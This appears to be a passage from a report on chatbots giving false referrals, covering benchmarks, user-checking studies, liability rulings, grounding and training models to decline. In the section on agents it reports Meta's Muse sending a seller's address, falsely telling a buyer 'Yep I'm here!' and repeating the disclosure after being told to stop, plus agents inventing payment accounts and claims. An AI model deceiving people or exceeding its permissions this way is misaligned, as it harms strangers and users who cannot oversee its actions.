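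### Shelters, legal aid and benefits

*HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark of 240 tasks, comes closest to testing referrals for people who need food, housing or money. In each task, GPT-4.1 mini simulates a person in need. The language model being tested talks with this simulated person for up to eight turns, searches a collection of social services and recommends some of them.

The benchmark's first main score is the share of tasks in which the model's search included exactly the right requirements, such as what the person needs and what restricts their choice. The second is the share in which the model's final recommendation contained exactly the right services. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.4 scored best on searches, at 38.75% (93 tasks), and Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored best on recommendations, at 67.5% (162 tasks).

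Every model did better on recommendations than on searches. A model can leave a requirement out of its search and still recommend the right service if the requirement makes no difference to the result. For example, it might omit that a woman has no identity document but still recommend a shelter that doesn't ask for one. If the database also listed a shelter that did ask for one, the same mistake could have sent her there.

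Models often searched incorrectly but, by luck, still recommended the right services. No model searched correctly in more than 93 tasks, so Qwen3.7-Max must have done this in at least 69. The same searches could produce more wrong referrals with a larger database, or one in which more services had strict rules. *HoosierHelp* warns that a missing requirement can affect whether a person is eligible, which documents they need, how they can apply and whether the service is available.

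The remaining 32.5% of tasks are not all false referrals, because the score requires an exact match. A model gets no credit if it recommends two suitable food banks but leaves out a third, although the person could still get food. It also gets no credit if it adds one unsuitable service to two good ones, which may lead the person to make a wasted trip.

The models chose from records in a database, so these results provide little evidence about invented services. They suggest that a model can fail to match a person's circumstances to a service's rules even when it has real records to choose from. The results also depend on the database being right. Nobody phoned the shelters to check whether they had beds, and the people seeking help were simulated, so no one tried to use the services.

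There seems to be no published test of whether chatbots send people to the right legal aid or benefits office. These offices often serve only people who live in a certain area or earn less than a certain amount, so a chatbot that asks about neither could easily refer someone to an office that has to turn them away.

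## Whether a false referral does more harm than other factual errors

A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle and one that gives the wrong number for a clinic have each made one factual error. There are five reasons to expect the wrong number to do more harm:

1. People who ask for a clinic's number usually mean to call it, while people who ask about a battle are often just curious.
2. The text gives no clue that a digit is wrong. A reader may notice that a date is a century out because it clashes with other things they know, but a wrong phone number rarely clashes with anything.
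3. People often pay the cost before they discover the error. The two tourists in Peru had paid for transport before a guide told them that their canyon did not exist.
4. The error can harm somebody who never used the chatbot, such as a stranger who gets the calls.
5. Many people who ask are hurried or in distress, so they are less likely to check the answer and have less time to recover from a false one.

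If these premises are right, false referrals do more harm on average than false answers to general-knowledge questions, even if many of the referrals do no harm.

### Expected loss

The average loss from asking a question is the product of four quantities:

expected loss = *f* × *a* × *u* × *c*

Here *f* is the chance that the answer is false, *a* is the chance that the person acts on a false answer, *u* is the chance that no check catches the error first, and *c* is the average harm from an uncaught error, including harm to other people.

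People who already mean to call have a high *a*. Hurry and errors that nobody can see both raise *u*, and harm to strangers raises *c*. Late discovery matters because a check helps only if it comes before the harm.

The table compares the two errors using invented figures, with the same error rate for both.

| | Date of a battle | Clinic's phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (*f*) | 5% | 5% |
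| Chance of acting (*a*) | 2% | 80% |
| Chance that no check catches it (*u*) | 50% | 70% |
| Average cost (*c*) | £5 | £10 |
| Expected loss per question | 0.25p | 28p |

On these figures, asking for the clinic's number does 112 times as much harm on average. Most of the difference comes from the chance that someone acts on the answer, which is 40 times higher for the clinic. The harm when they do act is only twice as great.

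The loss from a typical wrong number is also a poor guide to the average loss, because a few people may lose far more than the rest. If 99 callers in 100 lose 10p and one loses £990, the average loss is about £10. Inland Fireworks, which missed a legal deadline after using a wrong e-mail address, suffered one of these rare, large losses.

### Whether people check

One objection is that referrals are easy to check. Finding a clinic's own website takes about half a minute, so *u* could be close to zero. Google made a similar point when it told Consumer NZ that people can easily visit the links in its AI Overviews to learn more.

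Few people click the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

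Searches that produce summaries differ from other searches: for example, they are longer and more often phrased as questions. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) allowed for such differences and for each person's habits, and the gaps in clicking remained. They warn that their data cannot show that the summaries caused these gaps. They also counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary.

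These figures cover all searches, including those where people have little reason to open a source, such as looking up the height of a mountain. The records also may not distinguish someone who calls a phone number they read in a summary from someone who gives up, because both end the browsing session.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked more closely whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and made half the answers wrong. A button below the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Of the 199, 82 consulted pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. Links from the chatbot led to only 1% of these pages, so the people who checked nearly always searched for themselves.

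Participants were no more likely to consult these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This supports the premise that people can't tell from the text of an answer that it is false. People checked less if they trusted chatbots in general, and more if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. A request for a phone number probably seems easy, so people may be less likely to check the answer.

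Visiting more of these pages did not make people significantly more accurate. However, Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. A clinic's own website usually gives the correct phone number, so people who check a referral should benefit more than people who checked answers in the study.

Even people asked to judge an answer seldom open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on the references about 12% of the time for ChatGPT and less often for the others, but they mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study is small, though its results agree with Pew's.

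A link can also reassure people who never open it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 American adults in which reference links increased trust in AI search results, even when the links were broken or made up. Participants trusted the same text less when they believed that AI had produced it, so they were not simply gullible. Still, a false referral with a link may get less scrutiny than one without.

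Skipping the check can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes 10p worth of time and always catches an error, and a wrong number costs £10. If 5% of numbers are wrong, a caller who doesn't check loses 50p on average, so checking is worthwhile. If 0.5% are wrong, the average loss is only 5p, and the caller is better off not checking. More accurate chatbots could therefore lead people to check less, and people would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

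Callers also have little reason to count the cost to strangers. If 1.5% of numbers are wrong and each wrong number causes a £10 loss, the average loss is 15p per number, which justifies a 10p check. But if £4 of that £10 falls on the stranger who answers, the caller's own average loss is only 9p, so a self-interested caller will skip the check even though it would save more than it costs overall.

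### Errors that reveal themselves

Many false referrals do almost no harm. Someone who dials a dead number hears a recorded message and looks for another, but may believe a false date for years. If a wrong clinic number cost 10p on average instead of £10, the expected loss in the table would fall from 28p to 0.28p, almost the same as for the battle.

This objection is right about most calls to dead numbers, which waste only a few seconds. But people usually don't discover that a referral is false until they try to use it, and a trip into the mountains might waste a day.

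People may not notice some errors even after acting on them, such as when they e-mail an unread mailbox or call a fraudster. Someone in London who is thinking of suicide and gets only an American crisis line, as in some of the tests, may discover the error at once but not try a second number.

A false contact can also prevent harm. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a project in which AI agents work on open-ended goals. Within two weeks, agents running on Claude models tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or made-up claims, but only a few dozen reached anybody because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

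### Worse errors and older sources

A wrong dose of medicine or a wrong legal deadline can do far more harm than a wrong clinic number. People act on these answers too, and a wrong dose may do its damage before anyone notices. False referrals are therefore not the most harmful kind of error. The first three premises apply to practical advice in general, not only to referrals.

False referrals do differ from most other factual errors in two ways. People can often catch a wrong dose, because the packet gives a maximum and a pharmacist may object, but nobody checks a phone number before the caller dials it. A wrong number can also bother a stranger, while a wrong dose mainly harms the person who takes it.

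Another objection is that people got wrong numbers long before chatbots. Printed directories contained misprints and went out of date, and fraudsters have put false numbers into search results for years. Ovide (2024), in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found apparent impostors of the airline Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase displayed prominently in Google's results. She also cites a Fortune report about a man who lost $100,000 after calling a false Coinbase number he had found through Google.

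Ovide describes an experiment by Mike Blumenthal, who helps businesses with their Google listings. He and his collaborators tried to change the phone number on a listing he controlled, for a business called "Illusory Laptop Repair". The false number appeared in Google's results on the third attempt, and the exercise took about 22 minutes. Google notified one person connected with the listing, but not Blumenthal, who owned the account.

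These cases show that AI did not create the problem, but they don't rule out that false referrals do more harm than other errors. If anything, they support that view, because the man who called the false Coinbase number meant to act and did not notice the error in time. Ovide also notes that stressed people may overlook warning signs.

Whether AI makes the problem worse depends on how it changes the error rate and the chance that someone notices an error. On the pages Ovide saw, the correct numbers appeared at the top, and the false ones came with odd fonts and a web address that belonged to neither company. A chatbot that repeated a false number in a plain sentence would remove these clues, but one that gave only the correct number would protect the caller better than the search page did.

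### Where the claim holds

False referrals do more harm than errors about general knowledge when following them takes a lot of time or money, or when people can't tell that they have failed. Examples include referrals to distant places, applications with a deadline, and planted contacts for banks and airlines. False referrals to crisis lines also do more harm, because even a quick failure can matter there.

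The claim that false referrals do more harm than other factual errors is much weaker for a restaurant's dead phone number, where the caller loses a few seconds and can try again. It also does not hold when the other error is wrong medical or legal advice, which can do as much harm or more.

This conclusion rests on individual cases and on reasoning about what people do with an answer. No study seems to have followed people after different kinds of false answers and added up their losses. Such a study could measure *a*, *u* and *c* for referrals by asking people to find a real service and recording whom they call and what they check before calling.

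### Who bears the loss

A chatbot's false answer can cost a person money, and they may then ask the company behind the chatbot to compensate them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

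The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care and had negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that they had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

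The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. By this reasoning, a company cannot excuse a false answer by pointing to a correct link beside it. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and tribunal fees.

The chatbot had misstated a rule rather than made a false referral, but the same reasoning would apply if an airline's chatbot gave a wrong number for the airline's own helpline. It applies less well if ChatGPT gives a wrong number for a clinic, because OpenAI does not run the clinic and may have no record of its number. Business Law Today notes that the decision also has limited authority because it did not come from a court. Air Canada might have had a better defence if it had submitted the contract terms it said protected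 it.

A Chinese court awarded no compensation to a user who sued for 9,999 yuan over a chatbot's false information about a university. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the chatbot made up a campus in June 2025 and kept repeating that it existed. Its later replies included a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and a suggestion that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. City News Service instead describes the error as a wrong location for a main campus, and reports that he was looking up universities for a sibling.

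The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It ruled that the chatbot could not make a binding promise and that the developer had not authorised it to make one. It also classed the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had harmed him. He could not show harm, because the false information had not affected his later decisions.

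These two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Both required fault and a loss, and Moffatt had lost money while the Chinese user had not. They differ mainly in how readily they found fault. Rivers expected an airline to state its own policy correctly, whereas the Hangzhou court accepted that a developer has limited control over what its model generates. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that Chinese courts look at a provider's warnings and safeguards, including having the model retrieve sources before it answers.

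A stranger whose phone number a chatbot gives out would have trouble using the rule in Moffatt. Negligent misrepresentation requires the person suing to have relied on the false statement, and the stranger did not. The stranger would need a different claim, for example under privacy law.

Users will probably bear most losses from false referrals under either approach. Moffatt recovered C$125 in tribunal fees, but few people would start a case over a wasted bus fare. Inland Fireworks lost enough to make a claim worthwhile, but the ruling against it concerned only its late application, not whether OpenAI should pay.

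### When an agent acts on the answer

A chatbot's false referral does no harm until a person acts on it, but an AI agent can act by itself, for example by sending a message or booking a table. In November 2026, Meta announced that its personal agent Muse could phone American businesses for paying subscribers (Loosemore, 2026, *AI Agents Hit The Phones*). An agent that generates a phone number to call will almost certainly dial it, and no person sees the number first.

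Agents may also make more calls than people do. If 2% of restaurant numbers are wrong, a person who calls one restaurant has a 2% chance of reaching a wrong number, while an agent that calls ten to compare tables has about an 18% chance of reaching at least one. A stranger then has to answer an automated call, and the user may never find out because the agent still gets a table.

The best documented case so far involved messages, not a phone call. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let the AI agent Muse handle enquiries about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace and gave it his address as the pickup location. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, the agent accepted a lower price and sent the address to a buyer named Usman, who drove over with his wife and daughter. When Usman messaged from outside the building, the agent replied, "Yep I'm here!"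 Robb was out and did not know anyone was coming.

Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, treats the incident as a warning about privacy. The incident was also a false referral, because Usman went to a correct address but did not find the seller who was supposed to be waiting for him. Advice to check what chatbots tell you would not have helped him, since he had not asked an AI system for anything and had no reason to think he was writing to one.

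Meta said it was investigating. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on permission it already had. Robb says he then told the agent to stop sharing his address, but that it sent the address out again when he tested it with friends.

Other agents have given people false details about money. Anthropic let an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop, and for a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal Meta posts reporting that Muse had supplied made-up information about purchases. There seems to be no published case of a personal agent phoning a number it had invented, although Muse's calling feature was only a few weeks old at the start of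 December 2026.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agent makes the arrangements. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) asks whether a bot that books the wrong holiday was acting for the traveller, the booking platform or the hotel. Terms of use often describe such a bot as merely a tool, but the firm warns that what the company told the customer and how the bot confirmed the booking may also count. Usman could similarly argue that Robb had agreed to the sale, because the messages came from Robb's account and Robb had put the agent in charge of them.

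Agents could also reduce the harm from false referrals. An agent doesn't get hurried or distressed, and it could check every number against the company's own website before dialling. People skip this check mainly because it takes time, which an agent would save them.

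## Looking details up in maps, directories and the web

Grounding can prevent many invented referrals because the chatbot copies details, such as a clinic's phone number, from a current record instead of generating them from its training. But the chatbot still has to find the right record, apply the clinic's conditions and copy the details correctly, and the record has to be accurate.

### One request, step by step

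Suppose a man in Dayton, Ohio, asks a chatbot for a free dental clinic that is open on Saturday. The system first has to establish where he is, because it can't search for clinics near him without coordinates or a named town. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that developers who connect Gemini models to Google Maps can send the user's latitude and longitude with the question. Even with coordinates, the system has to ask him where he lives, because he may be at work in the next county and the clinic may accept only residents of its own county.

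A system can also have the location and use it poorly. *Project Riley* (Ortigoso, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency chatbot called Armando, which was given the Lisbon address of a fire and documents listing emergency numbers from around the world. When the user asked which number to call, Armando advised them to make sure they were in the right country, and mentioned 112 only as an example of a number that works in much of Europe. Without the documents, it had suggested 911 or a local number. The lookup helped, but the user still had to work out which number applied. The comparison covered only three prompts, on a small model.

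The system then turns the man's question into one or more searches. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a request for sushi restaurants near a New York hotel might become three map searches, including a broader one for Japanese restaurants. The broader search finds more places, but some may not serve sushi. Similarly, a search for "dentists in Dayton open Saturday" would find plenty of dentists who charge. Models often drop conditions when they write these searches, as they did in the HoosierHelp benchmark.

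The system can filter the results by hours and eligibility only if its source records both. Google Cloud's sample list of the properties Gemini can use includes address, opening hours, payment options and wheelchair access, but not who may use a service or whether treatment is free. With these properties, the system could rule out a clinic that closes at weekends, but not one that treats only uninsured adults from the county. A good directory of social services has a field for eligibility.

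Some fields, such as opening hours, will be empty. A filter that treats missing hours as "closed" hides clinics that may be open, while one that treats them as "open" may send people to clinics that are closed. A better answer includes the clinic and tells the man to ring first. Even complete hours can mislead, since a clinic may open every Saturday but have a dentist there only on the first Saturday of the month.

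Once the system has chosen a clinic, it should copy the name, address and phone number unchanged, because each rewrite can introduce an error. Armando generates several rounds of discussion between simulated characters before it answers. Ortigoso and colleagues found that facts supplied at the start could become diluted or distorted during the discussion, so they moved the lookup to just before the final answer.

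The answer should also show where the details came from and when somebody last checked them. Google requires developers to display Maps sources immediately after the text they support, and users must be able to view them within one interaction. For voice assistants, the sources appear on a companion screen, so a driver who hears a phone number can't safely look at its source. In Google Cloud's examples, the data for each source consists mainly of a link, a name and a place identifier. It doesn't include the date the details were last checked, so the man in Dayton couldn't tell whether anyone had confirmed the Saturday hours this year. Because people seldom open source links, a date in the answer itself, such as "checked in October 2026", would probably help him more than a link.

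If no clinic matches, the system needs a fallback. It can relax one condition at a time and tell the man which one, such as by offering a free clinic that opens on Friday or a low-cost one that opens on Saturday. It can also suggest that he dial 211, where a specialist may know of clinics that the database lacks, or decline to name a clinic. The main danger is that the model names one from memory instead. Another is that a search that fails for technical reasons can look the same as one that found no clinics. If the software doesn't distinguish the two, the chatbot may tell the man that Dayton has no free dental clinic when the database was merely offline.

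Small failure rates add up over these steps. If the location, search, filter, copying and record are each right 97% of the time, independently, the man gets a correct referral only about 86% of the time.

### Models that go outside the data

Most evidence on how well models keep to a database comes from travel-planning tests. For *ItinBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a database of 500 restaurants, 105 hotels and 322 attractions in Philadelphia and had five models plan trips of two to four days. They counted a plan as "out of pool" if it included any place not in the database.

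| Model | Whole database | Whole database, short route requested | Only matching entries, short route requested | Search tools, short route requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 51% | 20.7% | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 52% | 52% | 11% | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 20% | 28% | 20.7% |
| o1 | 6% | 12% | 30% | 27% |

When the models received only the entries that matched the traveller's preferences, Llama and Mistral went outside the data much less often, but the other three did so more often. The filter may sometimes have left too few places to fill several days, leading these three to add others from memory. If so, requests with many conditions, such as one for a free clinic open on Saturday, most need a fallback.

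These percentages overstate the error rate for a single referral, because a plan names many places. If a plan had 20 places and each had the same independent chance of coming from outside the database, a rate of 20% per plan would mean about 1.1% per place. A place outside the database may also be a real Philadelphia restaurant that the model learned about in training. A traveller could still eat there, although nobody would have checked the details. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

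In the setting with search tools, the four models whose searches Wang and colleagues analysed set the search parameters correctly only 58% to 63% of the time. GPT-4o's mistakes mostly involved hotel and restaurant preferences, which were often scattered through the request and harder to pick out than a budget or trip length. The same problem may arise when someone describes a toothache, a lack of insurance and a weekday job in one long message.

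Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TripTailor*, found fewer departures from the data in a test covering 40 Chinese cities. GPT-4o kept entirely to the supplied information in 96.6% of its plans, DeepSeek-V3 in 93.3% and o1-mini in 78.0%. Some errors were fabrications, but more often a model mixed up correct information, for example by listing a restaurant as an attraction. A chatbot that made this kind of mistake with contact details could list one clinic's number under another clinic's name, even if both clinics' records were correct.

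Dividing the work into steps seems to help. When GPT-4o mini wrote a whole travel plan at once, 79.4% of its plans kept to the data and left out nothing essential. When the same model chose transport, attractions, restaurants and a hotel in turn, 97.3% did. The comparison isn't exact because the two versions received different information.

In *Behavior2Trip*, Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined 180 runs by hand and also list places absent from the database among the recurring errors, but they give no rate. Their best-known figure, that GPT-4.1 met every constraint in only 0.5% of the hardest tasks, doesn't measure how often it invented places, because the constraints include sensible meal times and the right class of hotel. The benchmark also can't be used to test whether agents copy contact details correctly, because Cheng and colleagues removed business phone numbers from the data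 to protect privacy.

A recommendation can name a real place and quote a real source but still make other claims that go beyond that source. *TRACE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recommendation systems on 10,000 simulated conversations about restaurants, hotels and attractions in eight American cities. The systems could quote customer reviews to support their recommendations, and the quotations matched the reviews almost word for word, with average scores between 0.98 and 0.999 out of 1. But when an automatic checker judged whether the reviews supported what the systems had written, systems built on language models scored only 0.03 to 0.05, and simpler search programs scored 0.11 to 0.19.

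For example, a chatbot might recommend a clinic for free children's treatment and quote a review that praises the dentist for being gentle with a child. The quotation would be accurate but would not support the claim that treatment is free. A true claim can lack support in the cited review, and the checker, a small language model, can miss support that a person would see, so the low scores don't mean that 95% of the claims were false.

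### Copying and blocking with ordinary code

Wang and colleagues compared their five models with a simple program that filters the database by the traveller's preferences and then repeatedly picks a nearby place. The program can only select from the database, so none of its plans included a place from outside it. Developers can restrict a language model in a similar way by having it choose a clinic and write the explanation while ordinary code fills in the contact details.

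One way to make sure phone numbers match the retrieved records is to have the model write a placeholder, such as "phone number of record 3", which the code replaces with the number from that record, so the model never generates the digits. The other way is to let the model write the whole answer and check it before the user sees it. The code finds anything that looks like a phone number, removes spaces and country codes, and compares the digits with the retrieved records. If the record has 937-555-0124 and the model wrote 937-555-0142, the code blocks the answer or puts in the correct number.

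It isn't enough to check that the number appears somewhere in the results, because a search may return ten clinics with ten numbers. The code has to check names and numbers together. If *R* is the set of name-and-number pairs in the retrieved records and *A* is the set of pairs in the answer, the code should release the answer only if

*A* ⊆ *R*

Every pair in the answer, such as a clinic and its phone number, must also be a pair in the records. This works well for a database with one record per clinic. A web page is harder to check against because it may list a clinic's number beside its fax number and the number of the firm that built the site, and the code may not be able to tell which number is which.

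Names are harder to compare than digits. A rule that requires an exact match would block "Harbor Street Dental" when the record has "Harbour Street Dental", and a looser rule might accept another practice with a similar name. Developers can avoid the problem by having the model choose a record's identifier and the code print the name. Google exempts place identifiers from its restrictions on storing Maps data, so an app can keep the identifier and fetch current details with it for each request.

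A rule that lets a chatbot give only phone numbers found in the retrieved record can block correct answers. The chatbot has to be able to give 911 or 988 even if neither is in the record, so the code needs a separate list of permitted numbers.

The rules protect only the fields they check. A sentence such as "you won't need an appointment" can be false even if the clinic's name and number are correct. The answer can also leave out a condition, such as that the clinic treats only county residents. Code can reduce these errors by printing the hours and eligibility fields whenever a record has them, though the answer will then read more like a form.

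Checking that an answer matches a record doesn't catch errors in the record itself. If a clinic closed in August and its record still lists it as open, an answer that says it is open will pass. A phone number that a fraudster planted in the record will pass too. If 4% of the records in a database have a wrong number, a system that copies them perfectly will give a wrong number about 4% of the time. The remaining errors depend on who checks the records and how often.

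### Who checks the entries

Open web search covers the most, including events that no directory lists. The Decoder's *Google brings live Google Maps data to its Gemini models* describes Google's example of a request for live music on Beale Street, in which Maps supplies opening hours and web search supplies concert times. Google reports that combining the two gave significantly better answers in its internal tests, though it has an interest in developers using both. But each website's owner decides what to publish and when to correct it, and nobody checks the web as a whole. Neither source would have been enough for the Jurilovca festival. A map would probably not have shown that the festival was not taking place, and a web search could have found the adverts for it.

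Map databases are more orderly. Google's Maps grounding draws on more than 250 million places, and Google Maps Platform says the data is updated daily. Changes reach the database every day, but that doesn't mean somebody checks every clinic daily. Google says that business owners, volunteers called Local Guides and ordinary users contribute information. PPC Land's *Google Maps uses Gemini to stop fake edits* reports that users suggested 80 million updates to hours, contact details and similar information in 2025. That is fewer than one update for every three places, and popular restaurants probably get far more than small clinics. Google warns that results "might differ from actual conditions of the road or venue".

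Fraudsters also add false entries to maps. Grundman and Thomas (2017), in *New Research*, describe people who registered fake businesses on Google Maps to defraud real ones or to charge customers exorbitant fees. According to Google's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, the company blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits in 2025 and removed more than 13 million fake business profiles. These figures don't measure how many false entries remain or how long the fake profiles were visible before Google removed them.

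Curated directories have far fewer entries but check them more closely. ThroughLine, the company behind Find a Helpline, lists more than 1,500 crisis services in over 170 countries. It scores each service on nine points and requires it to pass at least the seventh stage, according to its developer documentation. Staff get the details from the helplines themselves, repeat this "regularly", and test selected phone numbers and links. A number can still stop working between checks or be left out of the tests.

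ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* claims that half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. The company sells an alternative to those websites, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

For the man in Dayton, a regional 211 database is the most promising source, because its records should show who can use a clinic and what it charges. Inform USA's yearly check applies to these records. Signpost, a project of the aid organisation International Rescue Committee, serves refugees and other displaced people through local teams. A yearly check would be far too slow for its users, who may need a service that opened last week or an office that has just moved.

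| Source | Who checks entries | How often | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web search | Each website's owner, if anyone | Varies from page to page | Almost anything, including events |
| Google Maps | Google's software and analysts, with corrections from owners and users | Updates arrive daily, but not for every place | More than 250 million places |
| ThroughLine | Its staff, with the helplines | "Regularly", with daily maintenance | More than 1,500 crisis services |
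| 211 | Staff who maintain the regional databases | At least yearly under Inform USA's standards | Social services in the US and Canada |
| Signpost | Local teams | Depends on the team | Information and services for displaced people |

ThroughLine and Google check their listings differently largely because Google has so many more of them. One person making 20 calls a day could phone all 1,500 of ThroughLine's services in 75 working days. Google would need about 50,000 people working at that pace to phone 250 million places once a year.

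Checking a directory twice as often halves the average share of wrong records. Suppose that 12% of a directory's records go wrong each year at a steady pace, and that staff find and correct every error when they check. With yearly checks, the share of wrong records rises from zero after each check to 12% before the next, and averages about 6%. Monthly checks reduce the average to about 0.5% but take twelve times as much work. Staff can save effort by checking addresses less often than details that change frequently, such as opening hours. A chatbot's developer could also ask users whether a number worked and pass their reports to the directory.

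A service may be missing from a directory because it does not exist. ThroughLine reports that only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have a helpline. If a directory lists no helpline for a country, a chatbot should not give a foreign number instead, as several did in the tests of crisis lines. The directory may also be incomplete, which is more likely for local clinics than for national helplines.

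Checking one source against another can expose an outdated or planted entry. If the 211 record and the clinic's own website give different numbers, the system can prefer the number checked more recently, or show both and explain the difference. Agreement between websites is weaker evidence than it looks, because they often copy from one another. A planted number that appears on five forums may come from a single fraudster. It is much harder to fake a match between the clinic's own page and a record that a 211 worker confirmed by phone.

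## Teaching models to withhold details they do not know

When a lookup finds nothing or a chatbot has no search tool, the model has to answer from memory or decline. Declining avoids a false referral, but a model that declines too readily also withholds many correct phone numbers. Developers therefore need a rule for when a model should decline and a way to train the model to follow it.

### The threshold rule

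Suppose a right answer gains *b* points, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and declining scores zero. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*

This is above zero only if

*q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose the benefit *b* of giving a clinic's correct phone number is 1, and the harm *c* of giving a wrong one is 9. The model should then answer only if it is more than 90% confident. At 70% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so the model should decline and score 0. Plain accuracy scoring sets *c* to zero, which raises the expected score for answering to 0.7, so under that scoring the model should guess.

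Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in benchmark instructions. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*, and the model would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, as in the example, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

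If a benchmark does not state its threshold, whether a cautious model or a bold one is better depends on how serious errors are. If the threshold is stated, one model could do best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the application and the user.

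The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% confident in numbers that are right 70% of the time will give all of them and lose an average of two points on each.

### Examples of declining

Researchers can teach a model to decline by training it on examples. In R-Tuning, a method published in 2024, they ask the model training questions and compare its answers with the correct ones. They then train it to express certainty on the questions it got right and uncertainty on the others. The examples have to suit the model, because a larger model may correctly give a hospital's number that a smaller one gets wrong.

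*TIAR* (2026) compares R-Tuning with a newer method on six kinds of question that a model should not answer outright. It reports F1 scores, which are high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of those it should answer. Llama-3.1-8B trained with R-Tuning scored 91.7 out of 100 on questions with no known answer, but 69.9 on questions whose answers had changed since training and 56.0 on questions with a false premise. A request for the number of a helpline that does not exist has a false premise, so this kind of training may help least when a model must either correct the user or invent a number.

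### Training on true and false statements about places

Preference training uses examples of good and bad answers to make a model more likely to give good ones. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to geography. The paper's method, DynamicKTO, builds on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only answers individually labelled good or bad. For example, an answer that describes a ramen restaurant in Beijing as a noodle restaurant is labelled good, and one that describes it as a fast food restaurant is labelled bad.

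KTO has a setting, *β*, that controls how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. Ordinary KTO uses one value throughout, while DynamicKTO uses 0.1 for questions about whether a place exists, 0.3 for questions about how places relate to one another, and 0.5 for attributes such as a place's category. Wang and colleagues chose these values because some of these types of fact were harder for the model to judge than others.

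They tested the method on a version of GeoHaluBench, their multiple-choice benchmark of geographic facts, that includes the option "Cannot Determine". The table also shows scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general academic knowledge.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Existence | Relations | Attributes | Overall | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5% | 36.2% | 28.4% | 35.1% | 69.2% |
| KTO | 43.3% | 39.1% | 30.0% | 37.5% | 69.0% |
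| ORPO, another preference method | 43.8% | 43.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 68.2% |
| DynamicKTO | 57.2% | 42.6% | 46.0% | 48.6% | 63.8% |

DynamicKTO raised overall accuracy from 0.35 to 0.49, well above the other methods, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic questions, by 5.3 percentage points. The other methods lowered it by a point or less. On tests of instruction following and reasoning, the model lost only about one point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model kept its general abilities. That is a generous reading of the MMLU result, since the drop means about one more wrong answer in every 19 questions.

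Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B to make up false places for both training and testing, so part of the gain on existence questions may come from recognising that model's style of invention rather than from knowledge of Beijing. This would not explain the gain on attribute questions, where the wrong options were real values from elsewhere in the data.

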